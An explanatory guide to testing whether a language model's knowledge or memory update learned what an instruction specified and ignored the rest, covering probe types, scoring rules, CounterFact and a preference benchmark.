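# How to evaluate whether a language model learned exactly what an update instruction asked for and ignored the rest

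## What is being tested: updates, instructions and four kinds of probe

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a large body of text. Its knowledge then stays fixed until someone changes it. A user can paste new material into the prompt, but the effect ends with the conversation. An *update* is a change meant to last longer. It can go into the model's weights (the numbers set during training), a separate memory that the model has learned to write to and read from, or stored text that the model will read later. Models need updates because facts go out of date, every organisation has its own procedures, and people expect an assistant to remember them.

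Most documents contain some information worth learning and some that isn't. An *update instruction* is a description, in ordinary language, of what a model should learn from a document and what it should ignore. Checking whether a model followed the instruction is harder than checking whether it learned something, because the evaluator must also check that the model didn't learn what it was supposed to ignore.

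### One instruction, four questions

*Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) describes a clinic that wants an AI agent to support patients after surgery. The clinic has years of transcripts of calls between nurses and patients. Its doctors want the agent to use the transcripts to learn when to call a doctor, but not to pick up the drug doses in them, which are out of date.

Suppose that in one transcript a nurse says that a temperature of 38.5°C after a gallbladder operation means calling the surgeon, and also mentions a painkiller dose that the clinic has since lowered. A *probe* is a question put to the model after the update, with a rule for scoring the answer. This transcript calls for four kinds:

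- A *positive probe* asks about something the instruction said to learn. "After gallbladder surgery, at what temperature should someone call the surgeon?"
- An *ignore probe* asks about something that is in the document but that the instruction excluded. "How much of the painkiller can the patient take?" If the old dose comes back, that is a *leak*.
- A *neighbour probe* asks about something that is not in the document but resembles what the model learned. "At what temperature should the clinic postpone a flu vaccination?" This is also a question about fever and a threshold, and the transcript has no bearing on it.
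- A *retention probe* comes from an earlier update. If the agent learned a billing rule last month, the tester asks about the billing rule again.

Ignore probes and neighbour probes are both *control probes*, meaning the update should not change their answers. A model's *selectivity* is the share of ignore probes whose answers the excluded content did not change. Its *specificity*, which many papers call locality, is the share of neighbour probes whose answers did not change.

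### Where an update is kept, and how to write it down

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts memory into three forms that match the three places above: parametric (weights), latent (learned memory) and token-level (stored text). For a tester, they differ mainly in how much can be found out without querying the model. According to *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), stored text gives the best support for tracing and deleting an item, and memory inside the model gives the worst. If the clinic's agent keeps notes in a file, a tester can search it for the old dose, which isn't possible with a table of weights. But the file shows only what the agent stored, and the agent may still overlook or misapply a note, so stored text needs probes too.

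Learned memory is the least familiar of the three. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives MemoryLLM and Titans as examples of systems that can write to such a memory while in use. MemoryLLM turns each document into 256 vectors (lists of numbers) at every layer of the network and adds them to a store that the model uses when it answers. Bennett and colleagues modified MemoryLLM so that the vectors depend on the instruction as well as the document.

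Their notation for one update is

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, I_t, D_t)

Here D_t is the document at step t, I_t is its accompanying instruction, and M_{t−1} and M_t are the memory before and after the update. The update rule U can be any procedure that turns M_{t−1} into M_t. After the update, the model gives answer y to question q with probability p(y | q, M_t). A system that treats all documents alike is the special case in which I_t never changes. Bennett and colleagues wrote this for learned memory, but M can also stand for a text file or the model's weights.

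The tester runs probes after every step. A retention probe about step s, run after step t, has a *lag* of t − s. For example, if the tester asks about a billing rule from step 3 again after step 10, the lag is 7.

### Why one kind of probe is not enough

Consider four models that each get something badly wrong. "Retention" here means an earlier positive probe, asked again.

| What the model does | Positive | Ignore | Neighbour | Retention |
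|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Absorbs everything in the document | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Applies what it learned too widely | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Keeps only the latest update | passes | passes | passes | fails |

The first two rows matter most because they describe trivial strategies that each get a perfect score on a badly chosen test. A model that learns nothing passes every control probe, and one that absorbs everything passes every positive probe.

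*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested methods of *knowledge editing*, which change a model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. After 1,000 edits in a row, a method called GRACE had a perfect score on unrelated questions but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared four editing methods with an unedited model on the RippleEdits benchmark. When GPT-J wrote its answers freely, the unedited model scored 54.3% and the best editing method scored 53.7%. Part of RippleEdits checks that the model still knows what it knew before, and an unedited model gets all of those questions right by construction.

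At the other end, Bennett and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B the documents and instructions directly in its prompt. It answered 98.5% of the positive probes correctly, but its selectivity was 1.2%, meaning it repeated nearly everything it had been instructed to ignore.

A plain average of such scores hides the problem, so researchers usually combine them with the *harmonic mean*. For three scores a, b and c it is

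H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A model that scores 70, 70 and 70 and a model that scores 100, 100 and 10 both have a plain average of 70. The first model's harmonic mean is also 70, but the second's is 3 / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1) = 25. The harmonic mean of three scores can never exceed three times the lowest, however high the other two are. Gemma's three scores, including a specificity of 30.1, have a plain average of 43.3 and a harmonic mean of 3.4.

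The harmonic mean formula fails when any score is zero, because it divides by each score. The sensible convention is to set the result to zero, since the mean approaches zero as any score does. When Bennett and colleagues chose among five prompts for one of their comparison systems, they instead left out a score that was 0 for all five. This was harmless because the prompts were tied on that score, but routinely leaving out zeros would hide the failures that the harmonic mean is meant to expose.

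### The baseline answer

A model passes a control probe if it answers as it would have without the update, whether or not that answer is true. The tester therefore needs that *baseline answer*, and gets it by asking the same model the same question with M_{t−1} in place of M_t. Some experiments use an empty memory, M_0, which is simpler and usually gives the same result. The results can differ when an earlier update touched the same subject. If last month's protocol taught the clinic's agent the new painkiller dose, the transcript should leave that dose in place, but M_0 doesn't contain it, so the baseline has to come from M_{t−1}.

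The answer given in a dataset is a poor substitute for the model's own answer before an edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 control questions from each of two standard datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. Its answers agreed with the dataset on about 33% of the ZsRE questions and 51% of the CounterFact ones. Scoring against the dataset would therefore attribute many mismatches to an edit that did not cause them.

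Positive probes need a baseline too, since a correct answer is no evidence of learning if the model gave it beforehand. The same applies to leaks. In one experiment, Bennett and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions in which one of four options fitted a preference the user had mentioned. They dropped 39.4% of the evaluations because one of their two trained models already picked that option with an empty memory. Their system leaked on 6.1% of the remaining ignore probes, compared with 24.8% if the dropped evaluations are included. Most of the apparent leaks therefore came from questions on which a model already favored the option matching the preference. The filter discards a lot of data, but the unfiltered figure is hard to interpret.

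### Three ways to score an answer

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the edit is that Watts Humphrey works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The neighbour probe is "Where does Mike work?" Mike is a different person, and the correct answer is still the Illinois Institute of Technology.

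One method compares the probabilities the model gives to two candidate answers, such as "Illinois Institute of Technology" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The model passes if the first is more probable. This test takes little compute and needs no judgement about wording, but it is lenient, because a model that now places Mike at a bank may still pass. Liu and colleagues made a series of edits to Llama-3 with weaker and weaker protection for other knowledge. On the CounterFact control questions, the candidate comparison score fell only from 89.3% for the untouched model to 87.1% for the least protected edit, although that edit had changed the model's most likely first token on about a quarter of the questions.

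Another way to probe the model is to let it write freely and then check what it wrote. This is closest to how people use a model, but the answers are harder to check. Exact string matching rejects "MIT" when the expected answer is the full name. On the CounterFact questions just mentioned, the model scored 21.3% under exact matching before any update. Accepting a match anywhere in a longer text can accept wrong answers. Pohl and colleagues had a model complete the sentence "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with Rome as the expected answer. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament, later added that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and was marked correct. Such false matches became more common once answers ran past about 30 tokens. A second language model can judge the answers instead. On 200 answers that people had also rated, the better of the two judges Pohl and colleagues tried agreed with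 the raters at least as often as string matching did.

The last method is *teacher forcing*. The tester feeds the model the correct answer up to some point and checks whether its top choice for the next token is correct, then repeats this for every token. The score is the share of tokens it gets right. Suppose the correct answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology", but the model wrongly places Mike's job in Massachusetts. Counting each word as one token, the model gets "Illinois" wrong. Once the tester supplies that word, it gets "Institute", "of" and "Technology" right, so it scores 75% despite having the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that on ZsRE questions where Llama-3's own answer disagreed with the dataset, it still got 37.6% of the tokens right under teacher forcing, against 40.6% where it agreed. Because these scores are so close, teacher forcing is a poor measure of a model's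 knowledge.

The choice of testing method can also change how editing methods rank. Pohl and colleagues compared four editing methods on CounterFact with GPT-J. MEMIT, which rewrites selected weights to insert many facts at once, ranked first by candidate comparison, third by free writing and last by teacher forcing. Free writing should count most for the clinic because its patients will read whole sentences.

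### What a fair test requires

Bennett and colleagues set three requirements for a benchmark. They knew of no real-world benchmark that met them, so they built two of their own, one from CounterFact's facts and one from chatbot users' preferences. A benchmark must present a sequence of documents, each with its own instruction, because a single update cannot reveal forgetting. It must allow probes after each update, because a tester who waits until the end cannot tell a rule the model never learned from one it learned and then lost. The probes must cover both what the model should have learned and what it should have ignored.

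The remaining requirement is that nobody can answer the questions from the document alone, without the instruction. This rules out a *shortcut*, a way of answering probes correctly without having followed the instruction or learned the content. If every nurse transcript came with an instruction to ignore doses, a model could pass by disregarding anything measured in milligrams, even if the instruction were blank. The remedy is to vary the instruction independently of the document, which Bennett and colleagues do by assigning instructions at random. In the clinic's case, one could run the agent twice from the same memory on the same transcript, the second time telling it to learn the doses and ignore the rules for calling a doctor. An agent that ignores the instruction will end up with the same M_t and give the same answers both times, so its answers will be wrong in at least one of the two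 runs.

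## CounterFact: false facts to learn and neighbouring facts to leave alone

Teaching a model something false ensures that it could not already answer a positive probe. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset built on this idea. CounterFact and ZsRE are the two datasets that researchers use most often to test knowledge editing. Each CounterFact record pairs a true fact with a false replacement and adds questions about similar facts that the edit should not change.

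### One record

Record 1067 is about Gazi University, which has its headquarters in Ankara. The edit moves them to Glasgow. The record contains four kinds of prompt:

- The edit itself is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", which the model should now complete with "Glasgow".
- Two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", should also lead to Glasgow. A model that has only memorised the wording of the edit will fail them.
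- Ten neighbour probes are about other organisations based in Ankara, including the airline AnadoluJet, the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society. The answer should still be Ankara.
- Openings such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" let the model write freely, so that a tester can see whether the new location carries over into ordinary text.

In the usual notation, a fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Here s is Gazi University and r is "has its headquarters in". The correct object, Ankara, is oᶜ, and the false one, Glasgow, is o\*.

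Meng and colleagues chose o\* from other objects that occur with the same relation in ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates. Glasgow is therefore wrong but is the right kind of answer. For the neighbours, they searched the public database Wikidata for other subjects with the same relation and the same true object. They expected a model to represent these subjects similarly, so an edit to one would spill over to the others more easily than to a random fact.

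CounterFact's neighbour probes detect damage that ZsRE's control questions miss. ZsRE's control questions come from anywhere in the dataset. For example, its record about the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, has a control question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. Meng and colleagues tested five editing methods on both datasets with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. On ZsRE's control questions, the methods scored between 23.2% and 24.9% and the unedited model scored 24.2%, so none of the methods appeared to have done any damage. On CounterFact's neighbour probes, the same methods scored between 30.9% and 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model.

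CounterFact has 21,919 records by Meng and colleagues' count (Bennett and colleagues give 21,918). They cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects. Neighbour probes often recur, so the dataset has only 82,650 distinct ones, compared with about 219,000 if each record had ten of its own. Even within record 1067, two of the ten probes are about the same bank. A score over many records therefore rests on fewer independent questions than it seems to.

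### Three scores

Meng and colleagues define one score for the edit, one for its paraphrases and one for its neighbours, where s′ is a neighbouring subject:

Efficacy score = share of edits with P(o\* | s, r) > P(oᶜ | s, r)

Paraphrase score = the same share, on the reworded prompts

Neighbourhood score = share of neighbour probes with P(oᶜ | s′, r) > P(o\* | s′, r)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. Each score only compares candidate answers, which makes it lenient. The prompts also include no negated questions, so a model that has merely learned to produce "Glasgow" after any mention of Gazi University can pass the efficacy and paraphrase tests.

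The dataset's first use was to test ROME, Meng and colleagues' own editing method. ROME treats one layer of the network as a lookup table in which a vector for the subject retrieves a vector of facts about it. It changes the weights so that the vector for Gazi University retrieves the new fact, while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. These are some of the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, in per cent:

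| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning, or ordinary further training on the new fact, learned every edit but damaged most of the neighbouring facts. Capping how far each weight could move protected the neighbouring facts, but the edit then carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases. MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight changes, had both problems, while ROME seemed to have neither. The gap between fine-tuning and ROME was wider on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had a neighbourhood score of 10.3% there, compared with 78.9% for ROME.

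These models are small and old, but the results still matter because harder probes later showed that ROME's edits weren't precise, even though its neighbourhood score had looked like strong evidence that they were.

### Why the new answer is false

All of ZsRE's facts are true, so if a model says after an update that the Panzer 58 dates from 1958, it may have learned this from the update or from its original training. A false answer is unlikely to have come from the original training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured the probability that GPT-J gave to 1,683 false facts from CounterFact and a similar dataset. The average rose from 0.64% before any edit to 99.4% after a ROME edit. Bennett and colleagues also chose CounterFact's facts when they paired documents with instructions, because a model is unlikely to have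 learned false facts already.

A baseline is still necessary when the target is false. In the table above, the unedited model already scores 22.2% on efficacy. It would almost never have written the false answer, but candidate comparison only requires the false answer to be more probable than the true one, and both can be very improbable when a model doesn't know the fact.

This points to a weakness in the design. The model may never have known the true answer, in which case the edit adds a fact instead of replacing one, and that may be easier. The problem is worse for neighbour probes, which are meant to check that old knowledge survives. Liu and colleagues found that, by candidate comparison, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct passed 97.6% of the CounterFact control questions on which it agreed with the dataset (about half of them) and 81.2% of those on which it disagreed. So more than two-fifths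 of its passes came from questions to which it would have written a different answer.

All ten neighbour probes in a record have the same correct answer, which probably contributes to this. A model that assigns Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow for anything Turkish passes all ten without having learned where any of the organisations is based.

CounterFact has been public since 2022, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers in this field usually avoid the newest models because those may have been trained on the test data. A model trained on CounterFact's records might already connect Gazi University with Glasgow. Asking the positive probe before the update would catch that, but it might not catch a model that merely learns an edit more easily because the edit was in its training data. New false facts are a better remedy, and they are easy to make with Meng and colleagues' method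 of keeping the subject and relation and drawing a new object. The clinic could do something similar in a test copy of its transcripts by changing the temperature at which the nurse says to call the surgeon from 38.5°C to a figure that no real protocol uses.

### Mentioning the edited fact first

The original neighbour probes never mention the subject of the edit, so they miss a serious side effect that Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 Medium. If the text had already mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call edited facts that intrude in this way "loud".

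To measure this, they put the edited fact in front of every neighbour probe and named the result CounterFact+. One record makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The original neighbour probe is "The native language of Montesquieu is". The harder version puts the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" in front of it. The right answer is still French. GPT-J's neighbourhood scores, in per cent, were:

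| Method | Original probes | Edited fact first |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, because language models tend to repeat recent text and its input had just included the word "English" in a sentence about someone's native language. The damage from an edit is therefore the gap between each method and the unedited model in the same column. That gap grew from 4 points to 30 for ROME and from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, but only from 4 to 9 for capped fine-tuning. MEMIT scored best of the three methods on the original probes, and capped fine-tuning scored best on the harder ones. Capped fine-tuning still does badly on paraphrases, so it is not necessarily the best method overall.

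Users often mention the edited subject before moving on to a related one. A patient at the clinic may ask about fever after gallbladder surgery and then about fever and a flu vaccination. The tester should therefore write the neighbour probe for the vaccination threshold both with and without the surgery rule in front, and give both versions to the model with and without the update. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test dialogue or several edits at once, and they arrived at their probe by inspecting failures by hand, so they may have missed other kinds of side effect.

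Wang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-J and got nearly the same result for ROME, 30.4%. They also tested other attributes of the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, the prompt is "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The model preferred the true answer on 79.7% of these probes before editing, 11.9% after ROME and 17.4% after MEMIT. CounterFact's neighbour probes can't detect this drop because they are all about other subjects. Meng and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem in generated text. After an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

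Wang and colleagues trace both failures to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one. After an edit, some parts of the network attend far too much to the edited subject wherever it appears. To test this, they ran the edited model with attention weights copied from the unedited one in ten consecutive layers. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one kind of probe and by 90% on the other. This is good evidence that attention is much of the cause, but it covers only methods that rewrite the model's parameters. A learned memory or a text file could fail in other ways.

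*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of control question. The first three share the edit's subject, its relation or its object, and the fourth tests whether the new value has displaced other valid ones. By this classification, CounterFact covers only the shared relation. The *UNIEDIT* benchmark, built from Wikidata, covers all four kinds and combinations of them. Control questions that shared both the relation and the object were harder than those that shared only the object. Questions that needed several reasoning steps were no harder than simple ones and sometimes easier, probably because a longer question has proportionally less in common with the edit. A tester who wants demanding control questions should therefore look for overlap with the update and needn't make the questions complicated.

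### Measuring change instead of correctness

Even well-chosen neighbour probes need a good scoring rule. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues audited the usual rules and proposed an alternative. It compares all the next-token probabilities of the edited model with those of its own baseline, instead of comparing a single answer.

They use two measures. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

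KL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

where P(w) is the probability of token w before the edit, P\*(w) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if nothing has changed and has no upper limit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already applied it to neighbour probes. Liu and colleagues' own proposal is *top-k overlap*, the share of the k most probable tokens that are the same before and after:

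Top-k overlap = |S ∩ S\*| / k

where S and S\* are the sets of the k most probable tokens before and after the edit. With k = 1 it is simply the share of questions on which the model's first choice stayed the same.

Suppose that, for a neighbour of Gazi University, the unedited model gives Ankara a probability of 0.6, Istanbul 0.3 and Glasgow 0.1. After the edit, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The edit passes candidate comparison because Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow, even though Istanbul is now the most probable answer. Top-1 overlap is 0%. Top-2 overlap is 100%, since the top two answers are still Ankara and Istanbul, in reverse order. The KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1), or about 0.4 with natural logarithms.

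To compare the scoring rules, Liu and colleagues needed edits that did known and different amounts of damage. MEMIT provides a convenient dial. It chooses a weight change Δ that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

Here W is the existing weights, kᵢ is the vector for an edited subject, and mᵢ is the output that would produce the new answer. The vectors kⱼ come from unrelated background text, so the second sum measures how much the edit disturbs everything else, and a larger λ penalises that disturbance more. λ is usually 15,000. Liu and colleagues varied it from 150 to 1,500,000, making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch at each value. All columns except λ and KL are percentages.

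| λ | CounterFact: candidate comparison | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | CounterFact: KL | ZsRE: teacher forcing | ZsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 100 | 0 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 0.127 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 0.539 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

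Across the range of λ, candidate comparison changed by less than 3 points, while top-1 overlap changed by more than 21. The model with the best-protected edit scored higher on candidate comparison than the unedited model, which should be impossible if the score measures how much of the model's behaviour survived.

Teacher forcing gave a misleading result on ZsRE, where Llama-3's answers differed from most of the dataset's even before an edit. The score rose after every edit, although the model's first choice changed on up to 70% of the questions. Exact matching also rose, from 0.2% to as much as 5.2%. The most likely explanation is that 2,000 edits in ZsRE's format trained the model to answer in ZsRE's terse style.

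Liu and colleagues use Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well each score tracked the damage. It is the share of pairs of settings that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. KL divergence and top-k overlap reached a perfect 1.00 on both datasets. Candidate comparison reached 0.87 on CounterFact, and exact matching 0.20. On ZsRE, teacher forcing reached 0.60 and exact matching 0.73. These figures make the older scores look better than they were, because Liu and colleagues left out the sign. The teacher-forcing score and both exact-matching scores tended to rise as the damage grew, so they ranked the settings mostly in the wrong order, and candidate comparison was the only older score that ranked them mostly in the right order.

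The results also depend on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, candidate comparison on CounterFact fell from 85.8% with no edit to 68.5% at the weakest protection, and it ranked all the settings correctly. Top-1 overlap fell further, to 53.8%. Candidate comparison is therefore less sensitive than top-1 overlap but still useful, and the Llama-3 results show it near its worst.

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editing methods. On CounterFact, a method called WISE ranked ninth for specificity by candidate comparison, with 83.4%, but first by top-1 overlap, with 97.7%. WISE had learned only 18% of the edits, so we would expect it to leave most other answers alone. They also checked whether each measure ranked the methods similarly on CounterFact and ZsRE. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.10 for the older scores, about what chance would produce, and 0.82 for the new measures.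 This is encouraging, though a measure with a consistent bias would also give consistent rankings.

The new measures have limits, some of which Liu and colleagues state. The measures use only the probabilities for the first token of the answer, so they miss anything that goes wrong later. They also don't allow for different wordings of the same answer. If a model used to begin with "The headquarters" and now begins with "Ankara", top-1 overlap counts a change although no knowledge was lost. This may explain part of the steep fall on ZsRE. The strength of the protection is also only a stand-in for the true damage. It limits how far the model's internal vectors move, so a measure of how far its outputs move could be expected to follow it closely.

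A low top-k overlap is therefore a reason to check the answers, but doesn't by itself prove that the model forgot anything. It makes sense for a clinic to first use KL divergence or top-k overlap to find the control probes where the model's predictions changed most, then read the model's replies to them. The first step requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide.

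*MuEdit* (2026), an editing paper from November, still follows the older practice of scoring unrelated questions, including those in ZsRE, by whether the model's top choice matches a single expected answer. It also uses "specificity" for success on the edit itself and "locality" for performance on the unrelated questions, so comparing papers requires checking the formulas as well as the names.

### General exams as controls

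A general exam is an easier control to run. A common choice is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. If the model scores the same before and after an update, the tester concludes that the update did no harm.

Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, tested this with edits drawn from long passages, which are closer to the clinic's transcripts than CounterFact's single sentences. They wrote 5,925 control probes for two existing datasets. Each edit had a Wikipedia passage on a related subject, a random passage and a simple fact. They measured how similar the model's answers were before and after the edit with BERT Score, which is meant to capture meaning, and ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap of words in the same order. An unchanged answer scores 100 on both.

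Seven editing methods lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU accuracy by at most 1.6 points, from about 64%. On the targeted probes, the same methods lowered BERT Score by 14 to 23 points and ROUGE-L by 37 to 63. On one of the datasets, ROME lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 points, BERT Score by 22 and ROUGE-L by 52.

The three scales aren't equivalent. A multiple-choice question has one right letter, but a model can reword a long answer without being wrong, so some of the fall in ROUGE-L is harmless. MMLU also ranked the methods differently. On one dataset, AnyEdit did worst of the seven methods on MMLU and best on BERT Score. Much of the MMLU ranking may be noise, though, because there were only a few questions for each edit and the methods differed by a point or less.

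The exam has the same weakness as ZsRE's random control questions, because almost nothing in it is close to what the update changed. It is still worth running once, because it can reveal that an update has wrecked the model altogether. If the clinic's agent scored the same on MMLU after reading the transcripts, we would still know very little about whether it now applies the surgeon's fever threshold to vaccinations.

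## User preferences: telling leaked information from ordinary drift

A model is unlikely to place Gazi University in Glasgow by accident, so a tester who sees that answer can be fairly sure where it came from. Preferences are harder to trace. An assistant that suggests a dark roast to someone who likes dark roast may have remembered the preference, or it may suggest dark roast to everyone. An update can also cause drift, a change in an answer that has nothing to do with the excluded content. Bennett and colleagues' benchmark of user preferences has measures that separate leaks from drift. In it, a user mentions several preferences and the instruction names the one topic to remember.

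### One conversation and its questions

The material comes from *PersonaMem-v2*, in which Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 chatbot users and gave each of them preferences on everyday topics. Each preference has a question with four reasonable answers, only one of which suits that user. Bennett and colleagues combined two to five of one user's preferences, each on a different topic, into a short conversation. The instruction in the example below begins "Only remember preferences related to personal wellness habits", and the habits it lists include yoga, meditation and hydration.

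| What the user mentions | Topic in the dataset | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling isolated while recovering from a soccer injury | Health | learn |
| Family gatherings with homemade Mexican food | Food | ignore |
| Collecting coins from different countries | Collecting | ignore |
| Doubts about a career path after a hard physics course | Career | ignore |

This conversation gives one positive probe and three ignore probes. The labels follow the dataset's topic tags, which don't always fit the instruction. Feeling isolated after an injury is not a wellness habit, and the career doubts are arguably just as close to the subject. A model could therefore follow the instruction's wording and still lose a point. The best model gets over 93% of the positive probes right, so such cases can't be very common in the test set, but a tester should still check each label against the instruction's wording.

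The test instructions always target one of ten topics, such as sports, music or travel, that the training instructions never targeted. Jiang and colleagues hid most of the user preferences in everyday tasks, such as an email the user wants polished, and leading models chose the right answer only 37–48% of the time. Bennett and colleagues rewrote the preferences as plain first-person statements, which are easy to spot, so high scores on their benchmark don't show that a model can infer preferences.

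The model's answer is whichever letter from A to D it gives the highest probability. One of the prompts for the untrained models contains a worked example in which the user likes dark roast with oat milk, but the instruction covers only cooking. The example asks what to order at a new coffee shop and offers a light pour-over, a dark-roast latte with oat milk, a matcha latte and an iced macchiato. The prompt gives the pour-over as the correct answer, but ignoring the coffee preference doesn't favor the pour-over over the matcha, or even rule out the dark-roast latte. The model's own baseline answer is a better standard.

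### Four measures and how they are linked

For each probe, let p be the option that matches the preference, b the model's choice with an empty memory, and a its choice after the update. The four measures are:

Accuracy = share of positive probes with a = p

Leak = share of ignore probes with a = p

Preserved = share of ignore probes with a = b

P(Leak | Deviation) = share with a = p among the ignore probes with a ≠ b

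The last measure is the share of changed answers that moved to the option fitting the excluded preference. A model that changes its baseline answer has three other options, so if the excluded preference has no influence and the changes spread evenly, one in three will land on that option by chance. A rate well above 33.3% therefore suggests that the model is using the preference it should have ignored.

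Three of the measures are linked whenever the baseline answer is not the preference-matching option. In that case b ≠ p, so every answer with a = p is also a deviation, and

Leak = P(a ≠ b) × P(a = p | a ≠ b) = (1 − Preserved) × P(Leak | Deviation)

The table gives the results, in per cent, for the conversation each model has just read. The "memory model" is the modified MemoryLLM that Bennett and colleagues trained to follow instructions. The "prompt model" is a Llama-3 that they fine-tuned on the same data to use conversations and instructions in its prompt. The other three models had no such training.

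| System | Accuracy | Preserved | P(Leak \| Deviation) | Leak | Leak by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory model | 93.6 | 81.4 | 32.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Prompt model | 91.5 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3, everything in the prompt | 49.8 | 51.6 | 53.5 | 29.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3, with retrieval | 34.9 | 52.2 | 43.9 | 23.3 | 21.0 |
| Original MemoryLLM | 21.7 | 67.0 | 47.9 | 20.9 | 15.8 |

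The two trained models changed almost the same share of answers, 18.6% for the memory model and 17.7% for the prompt model. Of those changed answers, 32.8% counted as leaks for the memory model and 59.5% for the prompt model, giving overall leak rates of 6.1% and 10.5%. Evenly spread drift would have produced leak rates of 6.2% and 5.9%. So drift could account for all of the memory model's apparent leaks, but for only a little over half of the prompt model's.

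The formula fails for the untrained systems because Bennett and colleagues removed probes based only on the two trained models' baseline answers. On some of the remaining probes, an untrained system already picks the matching option with an empty memory. If it then gives the same answer again, that answer counts as a leak but not as a deviation. The difference between the last two columns is the share of ignore probes on which this happened, about 5% for the original MemoryLLM.

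That system chose the matching option on 21.7% of the probes for information it should have learned and 20.9% of those for information it should have ignored, so the instruction had almost no effect. For the memory model, the gap between the two rates is 87.5 percentage points.

The baseline is an empty memory, although each test episode runs through ten conversations, mostly from different simulated users. The earlier conversations hardly matter in practice, since the memory model's Preserved score was 81.7% when Bennett and colleagues tested each conversation on its own and 81.4% in the longer episodes. But a permitted preference in the same conversation can legitimately change the answer to an ignore probe, so not every deviation from the baseline is an error.

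### Removing questions the model gets right by luck

Jiang and colleagues had already tried to remove questions that a chatbot could answer without the conversation, and only about 30% of their generated questions passed all the checks. This filtering is not enough for measuring leaks, because a model that guesses blindly among four options still picks the matching one a quarter of the time.

This is why Bennett and colleagues removed the 39.4% of evaluations (3,225 of 8,188) on which either trained model already picked the matching option with an empty memory. Of the rest, 892 concerned the conversation just read. The filter applies to positive probes too, so a trained model that learned nothing would score zero on Accuracy instead of about 25%.

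They also recalculated the results with looser and stricter filters:

| Probes dropped if the matching option is the baseline answer of | Memory model: Leak | Prompt model: Leak |
|---|---|---|
| No model (no filter) | 24.8 | 34.4 |
| The model under test | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Either trained model (main results) | 6.1 | 10.5 |
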